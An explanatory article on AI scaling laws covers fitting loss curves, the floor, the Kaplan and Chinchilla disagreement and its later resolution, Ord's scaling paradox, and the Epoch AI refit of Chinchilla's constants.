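# Reading AI scaling curves from a few training runs, and the limit set by data

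## How a scaling curve is drawn and what a few points can show

A scaling curve plots an AI model's performance against the amount of some input used to make it, usually computing power, text or model size. Companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, rely on these curves because their biggest training runs cost too much to repeat. They train a handful of small models, fit a curve to the results, and extend it to predict how a run costing thousands of times more should perform. The formula they fit is called a scaling law. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, warns against taking the word "law" too literally, because the pattern holds within a controlled family of experiments and can change with a new architecture or a new mixture of text.

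Extrapolating from small training runs to large ones can go wrong for two reasons. The small runs give only a few points, and curves of quite different shape pass close to all of them. In large runs, a developer may run out of fresh human text, and then the curve itself can change.

### Training, loss and compute

A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. In an example from *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), a model given the words "So long and thanks for" assigns a probability of 0.44 to "all", 0.33 to "the" and 0.08 to "that". During training, the model makes such predictions across an enormous body of text. After each batch, the training program compares the predictions with the tokens that actually came next and slightly changes the model's parameters, the adjustable numbers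 inside it, to make those tokens more probable. Nobody has to label the text, because it already contains the correct next tokens.

Loss measures how badly a model predicts, so lower is better. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) uses the standard version, cross-entropy, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the true token, averaged over all tokens. The model above has a loss of 0.82 if the next word was "all" and 2.53 if it was "that". An average loss of 3.00 corresponds to giving the true token a probability of about 1 in 20, and a loss of 2.35 to a little under 1 in 10.

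The size of a model is its number of parameters, N, and the amount of data is the number of tokens it trains on, D. Training compute, C, counts arithmetic operations, in units called FLOP. For an ordinary language model it follows from the other two:

C ≈ 6 · N · D

*All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, a chapter of the online guide *How To Scale Your Model*, derives the rule that training takes about six operations (FLOP) per parameter for each token. Making a prediction takes two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how each parameter should change takes about four more. The rule leaves out some of the computation that relates the tokens of a passage to one another, which matters mainly for very long passages. By this rule, training DeepMind's Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens took about 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP.

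Each point on a scaling curve is supposed to show the lowest loss attainable at its scale. Reaching that loss depends on choosing good settings for the run, such as how large the parameter shifts should be. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) trained models of 4 to 34 million parameters and varied how many combinations of settings they tried at each size. With 4 combinations per size, no scaling law was visible, and 16 were still too few to estimate one. With 256, they obtained an accurate one. Each point is therefore an estimate, and it will usually be too high if the developer tried too few combinations.

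### The three-term formula

The formula in widest use comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, the paper that introduced Chinchilla:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the predicted loss, and E, A, B, α and β are constants that the fit has to find.

E is the irreducible loss, or floor. Text is partly unpredictable. For example, several words can follow "thanks for", and even a perfect predictor would have to spread its probability among them. Hoffmann and colleagues identify E with the entropy of natural text, meaning the unpredictability that remains after a predictor has learned everything it can. A/N^α is the penalty for finite size, the amount by which the loss of a perfectly trained model with N parameters exceeds E. B/D^β is the penalty for finite data, which arises because training stops after a limited number of steps on a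 limited sample of text. The exponents α and β set how quickly the penalties shrink as N and D grow. Doubling N multiplies the size penalty by 2^−α.

Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, fitted the formula to the Chinchilla runs and got E ≈ 1.82, A ≈ 478, B ≈ 2,144, α ≈ 0.35 and β ≈ 0.37. Other fits to the same runs give different constants. With these constants, the predicted loss is 1.82 + 0.36 + 0.35 = 2.53 for a model with 1 billion parameters trained on 20 billion tokens, and 1.82 + 0.08 + 0.07 = 1.97 for a model with Chinchilla's parameter and token counts. The floor, E, makes up most of the loss in both cases, but each run measures only the total.

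The formula has two inputs while most plots have one. Zhao and Ren (2026), in *Foundations of the Scaling Law*, point out that a curve against a single resource must either hold the other inputs fixed or choose them optimally, and the choice changes what the reader sees. Suppose a developer keeps the model at one size and only adds data. The curve then flattens at E + A/N^α, which looks like a floor but is just the limit of that model. Suppose instead that the developer splits every compute budget between size and data in the way that gives the lowest loss, the compute-optimal split. Moving a little compute from data to size must then bring no gain, and this condition works out as

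αA/N^α = βB/D^β

The size penalty and the data penalty therefore stay in a fixed proportion and shrink together as the budget grows. Their sum behaves as a single term, and the formula collapses to

L = E + K · C^−γ, with γ = αβ/(α + β)

K is another constant. With the constants above, γ is about 0.18. People usually assume this form when they plot loss against compute, and it has three unknowns: a floor, a scale and an exponent.

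### Straight lines and bends

In a power law, multiplying the input by a fixed factor always multiplies the output by a fixed factor. If there were no floor, loss would follow L = K · C^−γ, and every tenfold increase in compute would multiply the loss by 10^−γ. A logarithmic axis gives equal space to equal ratios, so that the step from 1 to 10 is as long as the step from 10 to 100. Put both quantities on such axes and each equal step to the right brings an equal step down. The result is a straight line with slope −γ:

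log L = log K − γ log C

Kaplan and colleagues fitted their curves in this floorless form, while remarking that performance must flatten at some point before the loss reaches zero.

When the loss L has a floor E, only the part above E shrinks by a constant factor, so log(L − E) follows a straight line but log L does not. The difference is hard to see when the loss is far above the floor. *Active Budget Allocation for Efficient Scaling Law Estimation via Surrogate-Guided Pruning* (2026) describes the straight line as an approximation that holds only in that range; closer to the floor, improvement slows and the curve flattens.

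Leaving out the floor makes a fit much worse. Barkeshli and colleagues took six models from Pythia, a family of openly published language models, and fitted loss against size with and without a floor. The exponent differed by nearly a factor of two and the squared error by almost a factor of ten. *Scaling Laws for Robust Comparison of Open Foundation Language-Vision Models and Datasets* (2025) gives similar evidence for models that match images with text. The researchers fitted formulas to runs below a compute threshold and tested them on held-out runs, where the formula with a floor had consistently lower error.

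The curve can have a second bend, at the low-data end. Zhao and Ren describe an initial plateau where a model has seen so little data that it does no better than a best guess, and the power law covers only the stretch between this plateau and the floor. Points from the plateau are close to useless for forecasting. *Scaling Laws for Deep Learning* (2021) reports poor extrapolation from them across its experiments.

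Extrapolation means using a fitted curve beyond the range of its points. It is much riskier than interpolation, which means using the curve between them. A good fit inside the range is weak evidence about what happens outside it, though people often present it as conclusive. *Revisiting Neural Scaling Laws in Language and Vision* (2022) fitted curves to the early part of training and compared them with later results. The constants that fitted best inside the range generally did not extrapolate best.

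A scaling curve also differs from a trend over calendar time. A chart of the best model's score in each year combines the effects of larger budgets, better methods and better data, whereas a scaling curve is meant to hold the method fixed while the input varies. Take a method whose loss falls from 3.00 to 2.62 when compute grows tenfold. If compute budgets grow tenfold in a year, loss falls to 2.62 that year. If they only double, it falls only to about 2.87. Yearly progress can therefore slow because spending is growing more slowly, even if the scaling curve has not changed.

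### Three points and two curves

Suppose a developer has made three runs, at relative compute 1, 10 and 100, with losses of 3.00, 2.62 and 2.35. Suppose also that the truth, which the developer does not know, is

L = 1.7 + 1.3 · C^−0.15

The floor is 1.7. The part above it starts at 1.3 and halves with every hundredfold increase in compute.

The power law without a floor that passes through the two end points is L = 3 · C^−0.053. It is a straight line on logarithmic axes and misses the middle point by about 0.04, roughly the thickness of a marker on most plots.

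| Relative compute | Loss, with floor | Loss, no floor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| 10 | 2.62 | 2.66 |
| 100 | 2.35 | 2.35 |
| 1,000 | 2.16 | 2.08 |
| 10,000 | 2.03 | 1.84 |
| 100,000 | 1.93 | 1.63 |

One can measure the gap between the curves vertically, at equal compute, or horizontally, at equal loss. At a compute of 100,000, the loss is 1.93 on the curve with a floor and 1.63 on the curve without one, a gap of 0.30. The curve without a floor reaches a loss of 1.93 at a compute of about 4,100, roughly 24 times less than the curve with a floor. When the curves belong to an older and a newer training method, this compute ratio is the compute multiplier, or how many times more compute the older method needs to match the newer one.

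Comparing the compute that two curves need to reach the same loss gives larger differences than comparing their losses at the same compute, because the curves are so shallow that a small difference in loss corresponds to a large difference in compute. The extra compute needed for a given improvement also grows along the curve. On the curve with a floor, lowering the loss by 0.01 takes about 11 percent more compute at 100 and about a third more at 100,000. Near the floor, the curves can no longer be compared this way, because the floorless curve reaches a loss of 1.70 at a compute of about 46,000, while the true curve never reaches it, however much compute is used.

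"Down" and "across" are directions on a graph, unrelated to vertical and horizontal scaling, which are two ways of using compute. Vertical scaling makes a single model stronger through larger size, more data or longer training, while horizontal scaling runs more copies, attempts or agents in parallel.

### Why the floor is so hard to read

In the example, the developer could have rejected the floorless curve if it was confident in the middle point to within 0.04. The precision required matters because real runs are noisy, due to random starting values and incomplete tuning.

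Exactly one curve with a floor passes through any three such points, provided that they bend the right way. If the middle run comes out at 2.63 instead of the correct 2.62, and the end points stay the same, the floor drops from 1.70 to 1.50 and the forecast at 100,000 drops from 1.93 to 1.86. If it comes out at 2.61, the floor rises to 1.84 and the forecast to 1.99. Reaching a loss of 1.93 takes compute of about 25,000 on the first of these curves and about 1.6 million on the second, so an error of 0.01 either way in a single run changes the estimate by a factor of about 65. An error of less than 0.04, which puts the middle run at 2.656, lowers the floor to zero and turns the curve back into the straight line.

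Over a short range, a high floor plus a remainder that shrinks quickly gives nearly the same total as a low floor plus a remainder that shrinks slowly. Zhao notes that an error in the floor therefore distorts the exponent. In the example, omitting the floor changes the exponent from 0.15 to 0.053. Only the bend in the curve distinguishes the two combinations, and in the early part of the curve that bend is the 0.04 by which the straight line misses.

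Three points also leave none to check the curve against. *Scaling Laws for Deep Learning* requires at least two measurements for each input that varies, and at least as many in total as the formula has constants, which means three for the one-input curve and five for the full formula. But with only the minimum, the curve can pass through every point exactly, and a wrong formula may fit as perfectly as the right one. A fourth run at compute 1,000 would help a great deal here, since the two curves in the table differ by 0.08 at that point.

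Such a run takes ten times as much compute as the largest one so far, so developers often lack it. When data grows in step with model size, compute grows with the square of the size. Lourie and colleagues calculate that one run at a billion parameters then uses as much compute as 64 runs at 134 million or 65,536 runs at 4 million. Points are therefore plentiful for small models, where the floor is least visible. Adding more points at similar sizes reduces the noise, but Lourie and colleagues expect a few well-separated sizes to be far more informative than many neighbouring ones.

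Forecast error grows with distance for a related reason, and for a straight line the growth has an exact form, which Lourie and colleagues take from the theory of linear regression. Let u be the logarithm of compute, ū the average of u over the K points, and S the sum of their squared distances from ū. An error in the log-loss of point j then reaches the forecast at u* multiplied by

1/K + (u* − ū)(u_j − ū)/S

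For runs at 1, 10 and 100, a 1 percent error in the largest run causes an error of 1.3 percent in the forecast at 1,000 and 2.3 percent at 100,000. The same error in the smallest run moves the forecast in the opposite direction. In the middle run, it changes the forecast by about 0.3 percent at any distance, because it shifts the line without tilting it.

That last result holds only if the curve has no floor. When the fit has to estimate one, the estimate in this example is most sensitive to the middle run, because that run shows how much the curve bends. The error of 0.01 in that run then becomes a prediction error of 0.02 at compute 1,000, 0.04 at 10,000 and 0.07 at 100,000. All of this assumes that the formula is right. Zhao argues for keeping extrapolation local because a new bottleneck, such as a shortage of good data, can end a trend that had held over several orders of magnitude, and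 no error band from the earlier runs would include that change.

The same problem arises outside toy examples. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) constructed artificial data that two curves fit almost equally well. At 300 times the fitted range, the curves differ 74.6-fold in the compute needed to reach the same loss. Lourie and colleagues repeated the exercise with real models, making independent estimates from 128 runs at each of four sizes between 4 and 34 million parameters. The curves agreed well near the data, but their floors varied greatly. The researchers concluded that an estimate of the floor is unreliable until the curve begins to flatten.

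How the floor is fitted can decide which of two methods looks better. In another experiment, Lourie and colleagues compared two places to put the normalization layers, the parts of a model that keep its internal numbers in a steady range. When they fitted a separate floor for each design, putting the layers after each block of computation appeared to win at sizes beyond any they had trained. When they fitted one shared floor, putting the layers before each block stayed ahead throughout. Both fits had predicted the performance of a larger, held-out model about equally well, so that test didn't show which fit was better. The researchers preferred putting the layers before each block, partly because that design was easier to tune and partly because it was ahead near the sizes they had trained, where they trusted the curves most.

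## Two studies that drew different curves: Kaplan 2020 and Chinchilla 2022

In 2020 and 2022, two groups of researchers trained families of language models, fitted curves to the results and reached different conclusions about how to split extra compute between a larger model and more text. Kaplan and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, favoured larger models. Hoffmann and colleagues, at DeepMind, found that model size and data should grow in equal proportion. The disagreement was expensive because the 2020 answer influenced the design of several of the largest models of the time, and researchers only worked out the cause of the disagreement in 2024.

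### Power laws before 2020

The idea that error falls along a power law predates both studies. For *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017), Hestness, Narang and colleagues at the Chinese company Baidu trained models on increasingly large subsets of data in machine translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition. The project used roughly 50 years of graphics-chip time. Error fell along a power law in every field, but much more slowly than theory had suggested. Most theoretical work predicted exponents of 0.5 or 1, but the exponents for language models were between 0.06 and 0.09. For word-level models the exponent was 0.066, which means that doubling the data lowers the loss by less than 5 percent.

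Hestness and colleagues also looked for the best model size for each amount of data, D. For word-level language models, it grew roughly as D^0.7, so the data had to grow faster than the model. Kaplan's group later found that the model should grow faster than the data.

Rosenfeld and colleagues (2019) proposed the three-term formula that Hoffmann's group later used, in *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales*. They fitted it to models with up to a sixteenth of the parameters and an eighth of the data, and it predicted the error at full size to within about 5 percent on both an image dataset and a Wikipedia text dataset. The studies that followed extrapolated much further.

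### Kaplan: a bigger model and a little more text

Kaplan and colleagues trained their models on WebText2, about 23 billion tokens of text from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The models ranged from 768 to 1.5 billion parameters. These counts left out the embedding parameters, which turn each token into a list of numbers, because the trends looked cleaner without them. Most runs lasted 250,000 steps, with about half a million tokens per step. The learning rate, which sets how much each step changes the parameters, rose during the first 3,000 steps (the warmup) and then fell slowly to zero. Both the warmup and the way they counted parameters turned out to affect the results.

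In Kaplan 2020, loss fell as N^−0.076 when only model size (N) limited it, as D^−0.095 when only data (D) did, and as C^−0.050 when the researchers allocated compute (C) optimally. Doubling the parameters lowered the loss by about 5 percent. On log-log plots, the lines stayed straight over eight orders of magnitude in compute and six in model size, but only slightly more than two in data.

For each compute budget, the researchers then asked which model size reached the lowest loss. The answer fitted another power law:

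N ∝ C^0.73 and D ∝ C^0.27

"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" (Kaplan 2020) suggested that "big models may be more important than big data." It recommended that a developer with ten times the compute make the model 5.4 times larger but train it on only 1.9 times as much text, because large models learned more from each token. Developers would waste compute by training a small model until it stopped improving. They would do better to train a large one and stop early, when its loss was still about 10 percent above the level it would eventually reach.

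The paper also warned of a limit to this advice. A separate analysis of overfitting implied that data should grow as C^0.54, far faster than C^0.27. If both trends continued, the compute curve would eventually predict a lower loss than the data curve allowed. Kaplan and colleagues calculated that the two would cross at around 10^24 FLOP, give or take a factor of ten, and concluded that their laws must fail at or before that point. They thought it was still many orders of magnitude away, but less than two years later DeepMind's Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter model, used 5.76 × 10^23 FLOP, which is within the estimated range.

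Developers meanwhile built larger models but trained them on almost the same amount of text. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (Porian, Wortsman and colleagues, 2024) says Kaplan's law influenced the size of OpenAI's GPT-3 and several later models. The figures below come from Hoffmann and colleagues, except for the ratios in the last column.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter |
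|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 |
| Jurassic | 178 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 |
| MT-NLG | 530 billion | 270 billion | 0.5 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 |

### Hoffmann: over 400 runs and three ways to read them

Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to more than 400 billion tokens. Most had over 500 million parameters, whereas many of Kaplan's had under 100 million. The team also matched each run's learning rate schedule to its length, instead of using one long schedule for all of them.

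Chinchilla 2022 estimated the best split of compute between model size and training data in three ways. The first method trained each model size for four different lengths, overlaid the loss curves and recorded which size had the lowest loss at each of 1,500 compute levels. The best size grew as C^0.50. The second method trained models of many sizes at each of nine fixed compute budgets, from 6 × 10^18 to 3 × 10^21 FLOP. At a fixed budget, a larger model trains on less text, so loss falls and then rises as size increases, and the lowest point marks the best size. This gave C^0.49. The third method fitted the three-term formula to all the runs and calculated the best split from it, which gave C^0.46.

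The two laws differ only modestly at budgets small enough for researchers to test. At 10^21 FLOP, Hoffmann and colleagues calculated that the best size was 4.68 billion parameters by Kaplan's law and 2.86 billion by their own. They trained a model close to each size, and the smaller one ended with the lower loss. Gopher's budget was 576 times larger. Scaling up to it from those two sizes gives about 480 billion parameters under Kaplan's law, with an exponent of 0.73, and about 69 billion under Hoffmann's, with an exponent of 0.50. The ratio between the two sizes grows from 1.6 to 7. The corresponding amounts of text are about 200 billion and 1.4 trillion tokens.

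### Deriving the split from the formula

The exponent for the best model size follows from the three-term formula with a little calculus. A fixed budget ties data to size, because C = 6ND means that D = C/(6N). Substituting this into the formula leaves N as the only unknown:

L(N) = E + A · N^−α + B · (6N/C)^β

As N grows, the size penalty shrinks and the data penalty rises, because each token costs more compute and the budget pays for fewer of them. The loss is lowest where the two changes cancel, which is where the derivative with respect to N is zero:

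−αA · N^(−α−1) + βB · (6/C)^β · N^(β−1) = 0

Multiplying by N and collecting the powers of N on one side gives

N^(α+β) = (αA/βB) · (C/6)^β

and therefore

N = G · (C/6)^(β/(α+β)), with G = (αA/βB)^(1/(α+β))

Since D = C/(6N), the data grows with the remaining exponent:

D = (1/G) · (C/6)^(α/(α+β))

The constants A and B affect the size of the best model at a given budget, but only α and β affect how fast that size grows with the budget. If the two penalties shrink at the same rate, α = β, and model size and data both grow as C^0.5. To get Kaplan's 0.73 from this formula, β would have to be 2.7 times α, so the data penalty would shrink much faster with extra text than the size penalty does with extra parameters. Hoffmann's group fitted α ≈ 0.339 and β ≈ 0.285, which gives the exponent of 0.46. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a later re-analysis, fitted constants that give 0.51.

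At a fixed compute budget, the curve of loss against model size has a single minimum but is nearly flat around it. Kaplan and colleagues estimated that a model between 0.6 and 2.2 times the best size needs at most about 20 percent more compute to reach the same loss. A developer can therefore miss the best size slightly without needing much more compute, but the flatness makes that size hard for researchers to measure. Small errors in the measured losses can move the apparent minimum a long way, and researchers use the minimums at different compute budgets to estimate how the best size grows with compute.

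### Chinchilla against Gopher

Hoffmann and colleagues tested their law by training Chinchilla with about the same compute as Gopher. Chinchilla was a quarter of Gopher's size and was trained on more than four times as much text.

With the constants given earlier for the Chinchilla runs, the three-term formula predicts a loss of 1.99 for Gopher, including a size penalty of 0.05 and a data penalty of 0.12. It predicts 1.97 for Chinchilla, whose two penalties are almost equal. Too much of Gopher's compute went into reducing a size penalty that was already small. Because the curve is so flat, even this gap of 0.02 means that a well-balanced run could have matched Gopher's predicted loss with about half of Gopher's compute.

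Chinchilla outperformed Gopher on benchmarks by more than this gap might suggest. It scored 67.6 percent to Gopher's 60.0 on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams in 57 subjects, and 65.1 percent to 54.4 on BIG-bench, a collection of varied reasoning and language tasks. It also needed less compute to produce each token, because it had fewer parameters.

The comparison was not perfectly controlled. Chinchilla also had a better optimiser, the procedure that turns errors into parameter changes, and a slightly different way of cutting text into tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues acknowledged that they had only two comparable runs at this scale and none in between. They also saw the best model size bend below a straight line at high budgets, which would mean that even their own law overestimates it. Still, the two laws disagreed by a factor of seven at this budget, and two runs were enough to show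 that the better model was smaller than Gopher.

### How text became the constraint

The DeepMind result became popular as a rule of thumb: train on about 20 tokens per parameter. Substituting D = 20N into the compute rule gives C = 120N², which is enough to make a rough plan for a training run. For Gopher's compute budget, it gives 69 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, which almost exactly matches Chinchilla.

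Applied to a model with 175 billion parameters, the size of GPT-3, the rule gives

20 × 175 billion = 3.5 trillion tokens

Under the Chinchilla rule of about 20 training tokens per parameter, a model with GPT-3's 175 billion parameters should be trained on about 3.5 trillion tokens. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on 300 billion, less than a tenth of that. Following the rule would have taken about 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP, nearly twelve times the compute OpenAI used. For the compute it did use, the rule gives a model of about 51 billion parameters trained on a trillion tokens.

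The 3.5 trillion figure is a rough estimate. For the same 175-billion-parameter model, Hoffmann and colleagues list 3.7 trillion tokens when they overlay the loss curves, 4.3 trillion from the valleys and 12.0 trillion from the fitted formula. These estimates come from largely the same runs, and their exponents range only from 0.46 to 0.50. All three estimates are far above the number of tokens GPT-3 was trained on.

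Under Kaplan's law, the supply of text was a minor concern, because a millionfold increase in compute needed only about 42 times as much text. If model size and training data grow at the same rate, as Chinchilla found they should, the same increase needs 1,000 times as much. Hoffmann and colleagues projected that a model with a trillion parameters would need 21.2 trillion tokens and one with ten trillion would need 216.2 trillion. At those amounts, the total supply of human text begins to matter. Even Chinchilla's training run went through its Wikipedia text 3.4 times and its main web collection 1.24 times.

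*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the 20-to-1 ratio gives the lowest training loss for a fixed training budget but does not account for the cost of using the model afterwards. A developer who expects many users can save money overall by training a smaller model on far more than 20 tokens per parameter. Many developers now do this, which further increases the demand for text.

### Why the two studies disagreed

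The learning rate schedule accounts for little of the gap between the two studies, although Hoffmann and colleagues blamed it. Their explanation was plausible, and for two years it was the only one in print. Kaplan's group had planned a single schedule for about 130 billion tokens, so a model stopped much earlier still had a high learning rate and a worse loss than it could have reached. This made short training runs look less useful than they were.

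Porian and colleagues found this by rebuilding Kaplan's experiment and correcting it one step at a time. They trained models with 5 million to 901 million parameters on two collections of text, in more than 900 runs. The results below are for RefinedWeb, a large collection of filtered web pages. Each row keeps the corrections above it, except that the last row drops the learning-rate decay.

| Setup | Exponent for best model size | Best tokens per parameter, across budgets |
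|---|---|---|
| Close to Kaplan's | 0.835 | 8 to 1,536 |
| Counting the output layer | 0.706 | 9 to 232 |
| Shorter warmup | 0.602 | 7 to 50 |
| Decay matched to each run | 0.571 | 10 to 39 |
| Tuned settings, no decay | 0.497 | 14 to 16 |

The first correction lowers the exponent by 0.13 by counting the output layer, which Kaplan's group left out. This layer turns the model's internal numbers into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. It accounts for roughly 10 percent of the compute in the larger models and roughly 90 percent in the smallest, so omitting it makes the line too steep. Suppose the best model size really grows tenfold when compute grows a hundredfold, an exponent of 0.5. If the count misses half of the small model and none of the large one, the measured size grows twentyfold and the measured compute two-hundredfold, so the exponent appears to be 0.57.

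Warmup accounts for another 0.10. Kaplan's 3,000 steps of warmup used about 1.6 billion tokens, which is more than the smallest models should have seen in their whole training. Those models had to train for longer than was efficient to reach a useful learning rate. The best amount of text therefore looked too high at small budgets, so it seemed to grow slowly as budgets increased.

Tuning the other settings lowered the exponent by the last 0.10, to 0.497. With half a million tokens in every step, a small model trained on a small budget gets only a few hundred parameter updates. Porian and colleagues chose the batch size (the number of tokens per step) and the learning rate separately for each model size, along with an optimiser setting. The predicted size at Chinchilla's budget was then within 15 percent of Chinchilla's real size. They kept the learning rate constant during each run, so the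 decay that Hoffmann's group had emphasised was not needed to recover the law, though it did lower the loss.

Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, reached a similar conclusion mostly with algebra. They took the formula fitted to Hoffmann's runs, rewrote it without the embedding parameters, and simulated models across Kaplan's range of sizes. In a model with about 10 million non-embedding parameters, embeddings make up half of the total. Leaving them out raised the exponent from about 0.5 to between 0.74 and 0.78, depending on which fitted constants they used. They then checked this on five real models with 0.8 to 4.6 million parameters. The exponent was 0.49 with all parameters counted and 0.74 without the embeddings.

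Pearce and Song attribute nearly the whole gap to the counting error, while Porian and colleagues attribute about a third of it. They differ partly because they set out to explain different numbers. Kaplan's raw exponent was 0.88, and the published 0.73 already included a correction for the large batch size. The simulation also included models with fewer than a thousand parameters, where almost all the parameters are embeddings. The size of each effect depends on the range of models and the order of the corrections, so the steps in the table are not fixed. Both groups arrive at an exponent of about 0.5.

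A scaling curve can fit its data closely and still be wrong, which should worry anyone who reads one. In the reproduction of Kaplan's setup, a power law explained 99.9 percent of the variation in the best model size, slightly more than in the corrected version. The 95 percent confidence interval for the exponent ran from 0.82 to 0.85, far above 0.5. The problem was bias in the points, not noise. The bias changed steadily with scale, which on logarithmic axes looks just like a different slope. These errors are all worst in small models, which are also the models that researchers can afford to train in large numbers.

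Porian and colleagues did find one possible warning sign. They plotted the lowest loss at each compute budget as well as the best model size, and a curve with a floor extrapolated well only in the tuned experiment. A developer whose loss curve predicts larger runs badly may have chosen poor settings for the small ones.

Researchers agree on the exponent but not yet on the formula. In the three-term formula, extra text lowers the loss by the same amount for a model of any size, whereas in Kaplan's the amount depends on the model's size. *Skaling* (2026) keeps Hoffmann's separate exponents but makes the benefit of extra text depend on model size, as Kaplan's formula does. On one large set of runs, its error for models bigger than the fitted ones was about a third of the three-term formula's, though the two were about equally inaccurate at the points farthest from the fitted runs.

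### Ord's scaling paradox

Both studies present the curve as good news, because a developer who spends more can count on a better model. In *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), an essay released by the research organisation Forethought, the philosopher Toby Ord calculates how much compute an improvement takes. He starts from Kaplan's compute exponent of 0.050, or one twentieth. If loss falls as C^(−1/20), where C is compute, the compute needed rises as the 20th power of the improvement, so halving the loss takes 2^20, or about a million, times the compute.

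In Kaplan's chart, the loss falls from about 6 to 3 while compute rises a millionfold, from 10^−7 to 10^−1 petaflop/s-days. Most readers don't notice how large the increase in compute is, because both axes are logarithmic and cropped to fit the data. The line runs from corner to corner even though the horizontal axis covers many orders of magnitude and the vertical axis only about half of one. Ord points out that any power law would look like this after such cropping, however weak the returns. The laws are therefore evidence of "poor but predictable scaling". Better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given loss, by a factor of about three a year in the estimate Ord uses, but they don't change the exponent.

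The arithmetic is right for Kaplan's curve, but that curve has no floor. With a floor of about 1.8, compute can reduce only the part of the loss above 1.8, so a loss of 3 can never fall to 1.5. Pearce and Song give exponents of 0.155 to 0.178 for that part, so halving it takes roughly 50 to 90 times the compute. That is still a large increase, but it is close to the step between generations of OpenAI's models. By Ord's figures, GPT-3 and GPT-4 each used about 70 times as much compute as the model before.

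Kaplan and colleagues used a thought experiment to explain why total loss is a poor measure. Adding a random string of tokens to every passage raises the loss by a constant, because random tokens are unpredictable. The model has learned just as much as before, but halving its loss is now harder or even impossible. They suggested measuring the loss's distance from its floor instead, since even a small decrease in that distance might improve quality significantly. They also expected that a smooth fall in loss could hide abrupt changes in what a model can do.

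The main reply to the paradox is that people pay for abilities, and small falls in loss can bring large gains in ability. Ord accepts much of this. He grants that the real-world effects of AI may scale far better than the technical measures do, and that spending exponentially more can be sensible if profits rise faster than costs.

Chinchilla's results partly support the reply. Its predicted loss was 0.02 lower than Gopher's, and it scored 7.6 points higher on MMLU. Its score of 67.6 percent, published in March 2022, was already above the 63.4 percent that a panel of forecasters had expected for June 2023. But the two models had the same compute budget, so comparing them doesn't show how much a larger budget improves ability. The gain was also uneven. Chinchilla did better than Gopher in 51 of the 57 subjects and worse in four, including college mathematics, where it scored 32 percent and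 Gopher scored 37.

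## Refitting Chinchilla: how many curves pass through the same points

Hoffmann's group trained its models carefully enough to overturn Kaplan's advice but made a mistake when choosing the constants of the three-term formula, which seemed to be the easiest step and came last. Researchers found the mistake two years later, and correcting it raised the estimated floor from 1.69 to 1.82. Even with careful fitting, very different curves can match the same runs almost equally well, a problem that more recent work examines.

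### The standard fitting procedure

Most researchers now fit the formula with the third method Hoffmann's group used. This requires a measure of how far a curve is from the runs, starting guesses for the five constants, and a way to improve each guess.

For each run, let z be the logarithm of the predicted loss minus the logarithm of the measured loss. This makes z a relative error, so a value of 0.01 means that the prediction is about 1 percent too high. A function called the Huber loss turns z into a penalty:

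z²/2 if |z| ≤ δ, and δ(|z| − δ/2) if |z| > δ

The usual value of δ is 0.001. The penalty grows with the square of the miss up to that threshold and linearly beyond it. A miss of 1 percent therefore counts 19 times as much as a miss of 0.1 percent, whereas plain squaring would make it count 100 times as much. This limits how much one botched run can shift the curve. The average penalty over all runs is the fitting error, which is separate from the models' loss.

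Hoffmann's group started the fit from a grid of 4,500 guesses, combining five values of log E, six each of log A and log B, and five each of α and β. From each guess, the L-BFGS algorithm adjusted the constants in small steps to reduce the fitting error, stopping when the improvement became negligible. The group kept the best result.

The fit needs many starting points because the fitting error has several valleys, and a search that only goes downhill ends at the bottom of whichever valley it started in. Even 4,500 starts don't rule out a deeper valley elsewhere.

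### Chinchilla's runs, recovered from a chart

In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI rebuilt Hoffmann's data from a chart in the original paper. The chart shows each run as a dot whose position gives the model's size and compute and whose colour gives the loss. They extracted the dots' coordinates and colours from the PDF, then used the chart's colour scale to convert the colours to losses. The scale has only 256 shades, so each loss is accurate to about 0.01. They recovered 245 runs and set aside five with very little text per parameter and unusually high losses.

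They then repeated the standard procedure on the remaining 240 runs. The last two rows of the table follow from the constants above them.

| | Published fit | Refit |
|---|---|---|
| Floor, E | 1.69 | 1.82 |
| A | 406 | 482 |
| α | 0.339 | 0.348 |
| B | 411 | 2,085 |
| β | 0.285 | 0.366 |
| Loss, 1 billion parameters, 20 billion tokens | 2.53 | 2.53 |
| Loss, 1 trillion parameters, 20 trillion tokens | 1.79 | 1.88 |

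For a model of ordinary experimental size, the two sets of constants predict the same loss. At a trillion parameters, their predictions differ by only 0.08. But at 20 tokens per parameter, the published curve reaches a loss of 1.88 with about a fiftieth of the compute that the refitted curve requires.

The published constants fitted poorly partly because Hoffmann's paper rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28. The formula raises numbers in the billions to that power, so the rounding inflated the data penalty by about 13 percent for a typical run. The unrounded constants fitted much better, but still worse than the refit. The rest of the gap arose because Hoffmann's group averaged the penalties for fitting errors over the runs instead of adding them up. The averages were so small that the optimiser treated further improvements as negligible and stopped early. One of the lead authors confirmed this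 after the first version of the replication appeared.

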